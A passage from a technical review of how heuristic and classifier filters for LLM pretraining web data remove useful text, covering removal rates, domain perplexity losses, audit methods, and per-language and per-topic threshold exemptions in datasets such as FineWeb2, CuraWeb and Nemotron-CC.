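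Removal rates varied much less between regions, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations', although the team had expected filters to penalise individuals' informal writing.

Language filters had a larger regional effect. One widely used classifier removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages or repeated the same text in translation. Others were English pages that the classifier misidentified because they contained foreign names. A developer who tests only the heuristic rules could miss this loss, because the language filter usually runs first.

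The share of text removed is probably much lower than these shares of pages, because length was the most common reason for removal and a page with fewer than 50 words contains little to learn from. A rule set that removes 47% of fashion pages might remove only a small part of all fashion writing. The repetition limits are a better place to look for real losses, since they can remove pages of any length. C4's obscenity rule removes long pages, so a count of pages understates how much text it removes.

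### A higher average and a worse fit

The removal rates don't show how filtering affects a model. FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, is the clearest published example of filtering that raises a model's average benchmark score but makes the model fit some kinds of text worse. In runs of 350 billion tokens, training on it raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC from 46% to 57%, and raised the aggregate score by about 2%.

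Penedo and colleagues also measured both models' perplexity on each domain of the Paloma test texts. In the table, a positive change in loss means the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts the text worse.

| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 | +0.85 |
| White-aligned tweets | 99 | 192 | +0.67 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +0.33 |
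| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 | +0.23 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +0.08 |
| Program code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 | −0.07 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 | −0.25 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32 | 23 | −0.33 |

A developer who saw only the benchmark scores would have had no reason to suspect the deterioration in the first four rows. The two rows of tweets also show why a comparison group matters. Perplexity more than doubled on the African American English tweets, but it nearly doubled on the white-aligned ones too. About four fifths of the increase in loss on the African American English tweets is common to both groups and probably reflects a shortage of informal, social-media writing. The remaining 0.18 is specific to the African American English tweets.

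Most of the gap between the groups existed before the classifier ran. The model trained on FineWeb had 2.5 times as high a perplexity on the African American English tweets as on the other group's tweets, and the ratio rose to 3.0 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu. Heuristic rules may have contributed to the earlier gap, but the published table has no model trained on unfiltered text for comparison. An outsider could calculate the missing perplexities from the models that the team released.

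This evidence comes from a classifier filter that kept less than a tenth of FineWeb. A punctuation rule that removes 10% of a pool would normally have a much smaller effect. The closest result for hand-written rules comes from the RedPajama experiment, in which C4's rules plus deduplication raised mean accuracy slightly but nearly doubled average perplexity on Paloma.

A rise in perplexity also doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost an ability, but it is a reason to run a more specific test. A model may predict tweets badly because they are full of names, abbreviations and unusual spellings, yet still understand a question written in the same style. A model could also have normal perplexity on recipes and still give dangerous advice about canning.

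### An audit in four steps

A developer can look for these losses in four steps, each more expensive than the last. The first two need no trained model, so it makes sense to finish them before starting any proxy runs.

1. **Read a sample of the deleted pages.** Concentrate on pages that only the rule under test removes, since the others would disappear anyway. If a kind of text makes up a share q of the deletions, the chance that a random sample of n pages contains none of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. In the recipe example q is 4%, so 100 pages would miss recipes altogether less than 2% of the time. For a kind that makes up 1%, the same confidence takes about 400 pages. Sorting the pages into clusters first, as Dodge and colleagues did, and reading a few from each makes rare kinds easier to find.

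2. **Calculate removal rates by kind of text.** Label a sample of pages before filtering, then divide the number removed by the total for each label. Do this for pages and for tokens. A random sample of 1,000 recipe pages would give the 80% rate to within about 2.5 points.

3. **Measure perplexity by domain.** Collect held-out text of each kind from the unfiltered pool, and test the proxy models trained with and without the rule. Keep the domains apart. If the loss on recipes rises by 0.1 and recipes are 0.5% of a mixed test set, the overall loss rises by only 0.0005.

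4. **Train a model on the deleted text.** Compare it with a model trained on the same amount of kept text, as FineWeb's developers did with the two parts of an old crawl. If the deleted text does as well, the rule is removing useful pages.

The filtering program should record every rule that each page fails. If it records only the first, the log depends on the order of the rules, even though, as *Olmo 3* (2025) notes, rules that judge whole pages give the same final dataset in any order. Pages often fail more than one rule. In the AboutMe data, the separate failure rates for Gopher's rules add up to 49% of pages, although only 28% failed at least one.

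The Olmo 3 team's published breakdown shows how many documents each group of rules removed, but not what types of text they were. A developer needs labels to find that out. *propella-1* (2026), which presents a system for labelling web documents, describes recent work on registers, or broad types of writing such as narrative, informational and instructional text. The web pages in HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual dataset, already have register labels. According to *propella-1*, selecting data by register can improve or harm a model, so the type of text matters separately from its quality.

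Labelling errors usually make a loss look smaller. Suppose only 70% of the pages labelled as recipes are recipes, and the rule removes 80% of the real recipes but 10% of the other pages. The measured removal rate is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%, instead of 80%. Checking a hundred labels by hand is enough to spot a problem of this size.

For the perplexity test, the developer should remove copies of the test text from both training sets. A model can predict a page well because it was trained on that page, and the audit should test whether it can handle new text of the same kind. Penedo and colleagues did not remove copies in their comparison because they wanted to see how well each dataset covered each domain.

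The fourth step also needs enough deleted text. A rule that removes 10% of a 200-billion-token crawl leaves about 20 billion tokens to train on, slightly fewer than FineWeb's usual run. A rule that removes 2% would require text from several crawls or a much shorter run. The resulting model should be scored on the domain perplexities as well as the usual benchmarks, because the benchmarks alone would miss the same losses again. Two runs on deleted text and two on kept text would take about 1,200 GPU-hours.

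### Other sources, later training and worthless pages

Developers who use strict rules have several good answers to these worries. The best one for code, books and mathematics is that they add such text from other sources. RefinedWeb's developers removed Wikipedia and arXiv from their web text because they expected users to combine it with separate collections. A code repository is a better source of programs than scraped web pages, so FineWeb's shortage of code may do no harm once the mixture is complete. The heuristic rules should run before the mixing, though, because they could otherwise delete the added books and code, as nearly happened with The Pile.

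Recipes and forum threads are harder to replace from other sources. Technical documentation falls in between, since some of it comes with the code and some exists only on websites. Adding speech transcripts, as the FineWeb team suggests, might help with dialects. Deas and colleagues found that most of the filters they tested were less likely to remove transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics or tweets, but they also note that such transcripts are not widely available online.

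Later training may restore other abilities. Developers usually train a pretrained model further on instructions and conversations, which could make up for missing dialogue and teach the model to follow the layout of a recipe. This training is less likely to replace billions of tokens of varied facts, because its datasets are far smaller. The experiments described here can't show how much later training restores, because FineWeb's developers tested models straight after pretraining and the audits of C4 and Gopher's rules covered only the text.

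Some deleted text is worthless, including menus, keyword lists and most of the pages that fail Gopher's 50-word minimum. So are some of the dialect pages. Deas and colleagues' readers thought that 51% of the C4 pages with features of African American Language were probably not by a native speaker. They also found harmful stereotypes less often in the version of C4 with the obscenity rule than in the version without it. Lucy and colleagues add that some site owners would rather keep their work out of training data. But calling deleted text worthless requires evidence from the deleted pages. *Nemotron-CC* reports that standard heuristic rules removed 18% of high-quality tokens, a result that *propella-1* also cites.

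A related argument is that a model can't learn much from a kind of text that is rare in its training data. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a statistical filter that measures how common a page's tokens are in the whole pool and removes pages far from the typical value. When the team added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English pool, the filter flagged nearly all of it as noise. It began to accept the Chinese text once the share exceeded 20%.

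The argument is reasonable for a language that makes up a tiny part of a small pool, but weak for large pools. In the recipe example, 0.5% of the pool is 100 billion tokens, more than three times as many as a whole FineWeb proxy run uses. Recipes also share their vocabulary and grammar with other English text, so a model doesn't have to learn recipes from scratch.

None of these audits shows a model losing an ability because of a heuristic threshold. Dodge and colleagues plausibly predict that models will do worse on text by and about the groups whose pages C4 removed, but they didn't test this by training models with and without those pages. Lucy and colleagues measured only what the filters removed. The perplexity results are stronger evidence of such a loss, but some concern a classifier and others mix the effects of many rules with those of deduplication.

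A direct test of the effect of deleting recipes would be fairly simple. A developer could train proxies on the filtered pool with and without the deleted recipes, then ask them 1,000 new cooking questions. Two runs of each would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, roughly as many as testing two more thresholds. Testing an ability that small models lack would require larger ones, and the same four runs at DataComp-LM's 6.9-billion-parameter scale would take nearly 15,000 GPU-hours.

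## Setting different thresholds, or exemptions, for different kinds of text

If a rule deletes most of the recipes in a pool, a developer can loosen the threshold for every page, set a separate threshold for recipes, or exempt recipes from the rule. Several teams have published pipelines that treat some kinds of text differently, sorting pages by language, topic or a classifier's quality score. Most of these teams tested the finished dataset, but few compared the new treatment with the single threshold it replaced.

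### Converting an English threshold to another language

Languages most clearly need separate thresholds. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so Gopher's minimum mean word length of 3 would delete nearly all Chinese text. Thai writers usually end a sentence with a space instead of a full stop, so FineWeb's punctuation threshold of 0.12 would remove a lot of ordinary Thai text.

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2 for more than a thousand languages, too many to tune by hand. They kept some limits, such as the 50-word minimum, the same for every language and changed only how the program splits text into words. For the other rules, they compared ways of converting the English thresholds automatically.

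Suppose that in English the share of lines ending in punctuation has a mean of 0.60, a median of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and that a threshold of 0.12 removes 8% of pages. In a second language, writers use less punctuation. The mean and median there are 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.10, and the distribution is roughly bell-shaped. With these invented figures, the methods give:

| Method | How it sets the new threshold | Calculation | Threshold | Pages removed |
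|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Keep the English number | none | 0.12 | 21% |
| MeanStd | Stay the same number of standard deviations from the mean | 0.20 − 1.6 × 0.10 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Quantile | Remove the same share as in English | 8th percentile | 0.06 | 8% |
| 10Tail | Remove the most extreme 10% | 10th percentile | 0.07 | 10% |
| MedianRatio | Scale the number by the ratio of the medians | 0.12 × 0.20 / 0.72 | 0.033 | 5% |

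The result also depends on which reference text supplies the statistics. The team tried both Common Crawl and Wikipedia. With Wikipedia as the reference, 10Tail removes 10% of Wikipedia's text but usually far more of Common Crawl, because web pages more often have extreme values.

### How FineWeb2's developers chose a method

The team divided the rules into three groups and chose a method for each. For every combination of group, method and reference text, they trained nine models, one each for Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. This required 207 models, each with 1.46 billion parameters and trained on 29 billion tokens. At FineWeb's rate of about 310 GPU-hours per run, training them all would take about 64,000 GPU-hours.

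The team skipped any combination in which a single rule would remove more than 75% of some language's data, or the rules would remove nothing. The unchanged English thresholds failed this check in two of the three groups. The team then ranked the remaining combinations by aggregate score in each language and picked the one with the best average rank.

| Rule group | Winner | Winner's average rank | Runner-up | English numbers | No filter | Data removed by winner |
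|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb's own rules | 10Tail on Wikipedia | 3.00 | 3.56 | skipped | 7.00 | 40% |
| Gopher's quality rules | Quantile on Wikipedia | 3.22 | 3.89 | skipped | 6.33 | 47% |
| Gopher's repetition rules | MeanStd on Common Crawl | 2.22 | 3.33 | 4.22 | 6.22 | 26% |

The first two groups had eight options each, and the third had seven. If all the options in a group were equally good, the gap between two average ranks would have a standard deviation of about 1.15 with eight options and 1.02 with seven. All three winners beat the unfiltered text by at least 2.7 standard deviations, so the filters clearly helped. But none beat its runner-up by much more than one standard deviation, so the choice of method is far less certain.

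Only the repetition group allowed a direct comparison between adapted thresholds and the English ones. The adapted thresholds ranked two places higher, a gap of about two standard deviations, but the team had picked them as the best of seven options.

FineWeb2 is therefore good evidence that some English thresholds are badly wrong for other languages, but it can't show whether they are right for English. Quantile and MeanStd keep the English rule's strictness in the new language, so if FineWeb's punctuation threshold deletes too many English recipes, an adapted version may delete too many Turkish ones.

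Automatic adaptation also needs clean reference text. Dagbani has about a million native speakers, yet 2 terabytes of text were labeled as Dagbani, most of it misclassified English and German. The stop-word rule removed very little of this because the team had drawn the stop words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, which contained many untranslated English articles. After they cleaned the reference text and recalculated the list, the rule removed more than 99% of the data.

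The team tested one automatic formula more directly. It set the language classifier's confidence threshold at the median score minus one standard deviation, kept between 0.3 and 0.9. They compared this with a sweep of thresholds in all nine languages and judged that the formula's threshold was in the best-scoring range for seven. The sweeps were noisy, though. In Turkish, removing 6.1% of the data gave a score of 9.3%, while removing 6.6% gave 10.2%.

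The finished dataset produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. The team had not used five of the 14 while designing the pipeline. Some datasets that specialists had built for a single language still did better.

### Looser limits for science and medicine

Text statistics also vary widely within a single language. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at IBM cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion, partly with two filters whose thresholds depend on a page's topic.

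One of these filters uses a readability formula that adds the number of words to the number of short words (three letters or fewer) and divides the total by the number of sentences. A page with 100 words, 40 of them short, and five sentences scores (100 + 40) / 5 = 28. Higher scores mean harder text. The other filter divides the number of tokens in a page by the number of characters and removes pages where this ratio is unusually high or low.

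Pages about science, education, technology and medicine had different distributions on both measures, and many were harder to read. The team gave these four topics looser limits so the filters would not delete good pages just because they were hard to read. They tuned the limits by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 35 billion tokens. FineWeb scored 51.94 without either filter, 53.20 with the readability filter and 52.78 with the token filter.

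The 1.26-point gain from the readability filter came from one run on each dataset. In a later test at the same scale, three runs on FineWeb had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the gain is probably real, though choosing the best limits would have inflated it somewhat. The gain is measured against using no readability filter. Emami Gohari and colleagues write that topic-specific limits worked better than a single limit but report no score for the single limit, so it is unclear how much the looser limits contributed.

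The team also tried looser readability limits for news and politics, business and finance, and personal finance. Benchmark scores fell, so the team kept the strict limits for those topics.

GneissWeb says little about over-filtering by the older rules because its pages had already passed FineWeb's filters. Those filters had removed the recipe from the start of this reference, for example, before IBM's team began. GneissWeb's readability filter might have removed it anyway. If 30 of its 100 words are short and a program finds only two sentences, the recipe scores 65.

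### Rules that mathematics and code can skip

Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, went further and let some pages skip rules entirely. Their dataset, from the company Essential AI, contains 24 trillion tokens. Every page must have at least 50 words and stay within certain repetition limits. A page that scores above 0.3 on a classifier for mathematics or for code then skips four further rules. Any other page is deleted if:

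- more than 95% of its words are different from one another,
- more than 60% of its words contain no letter,
- it has more than ten words from an obscenity list,
- its score for being in English is below 0.6.

An algebra page on which 65% of the words are numbers or symbols fails the second rule, but the filter keeps it if its mathematics score is 0.31 and deletes it if the score is 0.29. An exemption like this therefore adds another threshold, and the team report no test of the 0.3. They tuned the limits by hand and hope to automate or remove the step later.

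Essential-Web tested the text that survived filtering by taking a 2.3-billion-parameter model already trained on 320 billion tokens and training it on another 80 billion from its mathematics subset. The model answered 21.3% of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same model scored 26.4% with the best specialised web dataset and 4.8% with more text from DCLM-Baseline. The filtered pool clearly still held plenty of useful mathematics, but without a version that lacked the exemption, we can't tell how much of it the four rules would have deleted.

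### CuraWeb's precision and recall

The most extensive revision of the old rules comes from the Chinese company Meituan. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, checked each rule on sampled pages, using a model's labels and manual verification to see whether the deletions were justified. They dropped five rules that were often wrong or likely to delete specialist text, including the 90% limit on bullet-point lines and the 30% limit on lines ending in an ellipsis. They also loosened three limits:

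| What the program counts | Old rule removes a page at | New rule removes a page at |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 or fewer | 25 or fewer |
| Symbols per word | more than 0.1 | more than 0.38 |
| Alphabetic share | less than 0.8 | less than 0.26 |

Pages about mathematics, science and engineering, or code skip the heuristic rules and go straight to a classifier filter. A model with 300 million parameters assigns the topics and quality scores. It was trained on 500,000 pages labelled by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

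The team reports 90% precision for the revised rules and 90% to 95% recall for high-quality pages. Precision here appears to mean the share of deleted pages that deserved deletion, and recall the share of high-quality pages that the rules kept. The team doesn't give the sample size or the precision of each rule.

The new rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion pages (about 87%), while the old set would have kept 12.7 billion (about 33%). The developers conclude that traditional rules delete too much useful text, but retention rates don't show whether the additional pages are useful.

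Judging by the reported figures, most of the extra pages were probably not especially good. The revised rules deleted 4.9 billion pages. At 90% precision, about 0.49 billion of those deletions were mistakes. If these mistakes include at least 5% of all the high-quality pages, the whole pool held at most 9.8 billion high-quality pages. The new rules kept 21.5 billion more pages than the old ones, so more than half of the extra pages must have failed the team's own quality standard. The classifier filter then removed 11 billion of the 34.2 billion pages.

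The old set also seems stricter than Gopher's. It caps text length at 10,000, in units the developers don't specify, while Gopher allows 100,000 words. The original Gopher rules would therefore probably remove less than two thirds of the pages.

Models with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens averaged 48.07 on ten benchmarks with CuraWeb and 46.25 with DCLM-Baseline. CuraWeb also used new deduplication and sampling methods, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its rules.

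A separate experiment compared the full filtering pipeline with rules alone. Li and colleagues write that the two gave similar scores, but the full pipeline roughly doubled the amount of high-quality data. Adding a classifier filter to the same rules could only reduce the amount of data, so the rules-only version may have used the old thresholds. The page counts are consistent with this, since the full pipeline kept 23.2 billion pages and the old rules kept 12.7 billion. If so, the result is useful evidence of over-filtering, because the new pipeline kept far more pages without lowering the scores. It would still not separate the effect of the exemption from the effects of the looser limits and the classifier.

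### Exempting pages that a classifier rates highly

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia measured the 18% loss of high-quality tokens mentioned earlier. In *Nemotron-CC*, they ran a standard filtering pipeline on 13 crawls and rated the text before and after with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, counting pages that scored 3 or more as high quality.

| | Before filtering | After filtering | Removal rate |
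|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality tokens | 127 billion | 104 billion | 18.1% |
| All other tokens | 1,677 billion | 1,276 billion | 23.9% |

The pipeline's removal rate was almost as high for text the classifier rated high-quality as for other text, so the share of high-quality tokens rose only from 7.0% to 7.5%.

Two details weaken the case against the heuristic rules. The pipeline combined rules from C4 and Gopher with a perplexity filter, and the team don't report how much each removed. The classifier measures educational value and was trained on pages from FineWeb, which had already passed heuristic filters, so its ratings of pages that fail those filters may be less reliable.

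Nvidia's team now apply the filters only to text that their classifiers rate as low quality. They tested this by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, with 73% of the text from the crawl. All three versions below used the same text extractor.

| Filters applied to | MMLU | Average of eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| No text | 55.5 | 60.3 |
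| Lower-rated text only | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Compared with filtering everything, the exemption raised MMLU by 3.4 points and lowered the average of the other eight benchmarks by 0.3. The gain in an equally weighted average of all nine would be only 0.1 points. A developer choosing by aggregate score would therefore have almost no reason to adopt the exemption, even though it would be a large improvement for someone who cared mainly about exam knowledge.

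The exemption restored 23 billion tokens, about 1.6% of the resulting pool. A gain of 3.4 points is surprisingly large for so little text, and chance may account for some of it because each version had only one run. Repeats would have taken a lot of compute, since each run used about 41,000 GPU-hours, half of what FineWeb's developers used for all their experiments.

Even so, this is the most direct test of an exemption among these pipelines, because it compared filtering all the text with filtering only part of it. It also used a much larger model than most threshold tests do. The result supports the claim that the usual filters delete text that helps models answer exam questions. The final Nemotron-CC dataset uses different classifiers from this test, so its gain may differ.

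### Removing lines instead of pages

Another repair replaces page rules with a model that classifies each line. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb pages. After some manual correction, 86% of the lines were labeled clean. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter a sample of 10 billion tokens.

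Two people checked 726 of the lines. Their agreement with the model on whether a line was clean averaged 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small GPT-2 models trained on the filtered text did better on HellaSwag than models trained on the unfiltered text, even with up to 25% less data.

This method can remove a menu from a page and keep the article. Henriksson and colleagues name recipes as an example of good text, but they count programming code as low quality, so their filter deletes code that Essential-Web and CuraWeb protect. Their experiment shows that FineWeb's rules left a lot of poor text behind. It can't measure how much good text those rules removed, because the sample didn't include the pages that FineWeb deleted.

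### Which kinds of text get protection

The exemptions favour subjects that developers already test models on. Mathematics has GSM8K, programming has coding tests, and MMLU covers science and medicine. None of these pipelines exempts verse, song lyrics, forum threads, dialect writing, or fashion and art pages, which Gopher's rules remove unusually often.

Starting with mathematics and code is reasonable, because rules about letters and symbols misjudge formulas and developers want models that can calculate and program. But an exemption protects only the kinds of text that somebody thought to name, so it can't replace an audit of the deleted pages. Nemotron-CC's policy doesn't name any topics, but it depends on how a classifier scores quality.

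Loosening the thresholds for all text can keep kinds of text that no exemption covers. The recipe would probably pass all of Essential-Web's rules without an exemption, because those rules include no punctuation threshold and only 12 of the recipe's 100 words lack a letter. CuraWeb's lower minimum word count should also keep some of the short captions on art and fashion sites. At very large computing budgets, dropping the filters might even be the best choice.

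An exemption also depends on how well a classifier recognises the text. If a rule deletes 80% of recipes and a classifier identifies 70% of them for exemption, the share that survives rises from 20% to 76%, assuming the recipes it misses fail the rule at the same 80% rate. They may well fail more often, since an unusual layout could cause a recipe both to fail the rule and to be missed by the classifier. The classifier will also exempt some junk, such as spam pages full of cooking terms.

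### Testing an exemption separately from a looser filter

An exemption does two things at once, because it protects one kind of text and also lowers the total removal rate. To tell which effect matters, a developer could train proxy models on four versions of the pool:

1. The original threshold for every page.
2. The original threshold with the exemption.
3. A looser threshold for every page, with the same removal rate as version 2.
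4. The original threshold, plus randomly chosen deleted pages with as many tokens as the exemption restores.

If version 2 does no better than version 3, the developer can loosen the threshold and skip the classifier. If version 2 does no better than version 4, the gain didn't depend on the kind of text. With two runs per version, the test would take about 2,500 GPU-hours at FineWeb's scale.

An exemption may restore only 1% or 2% of the pool, so the developer should also compare perplexity by domain, as in the audit described earlier. The comparison should include several kinds of text that have no exemption.
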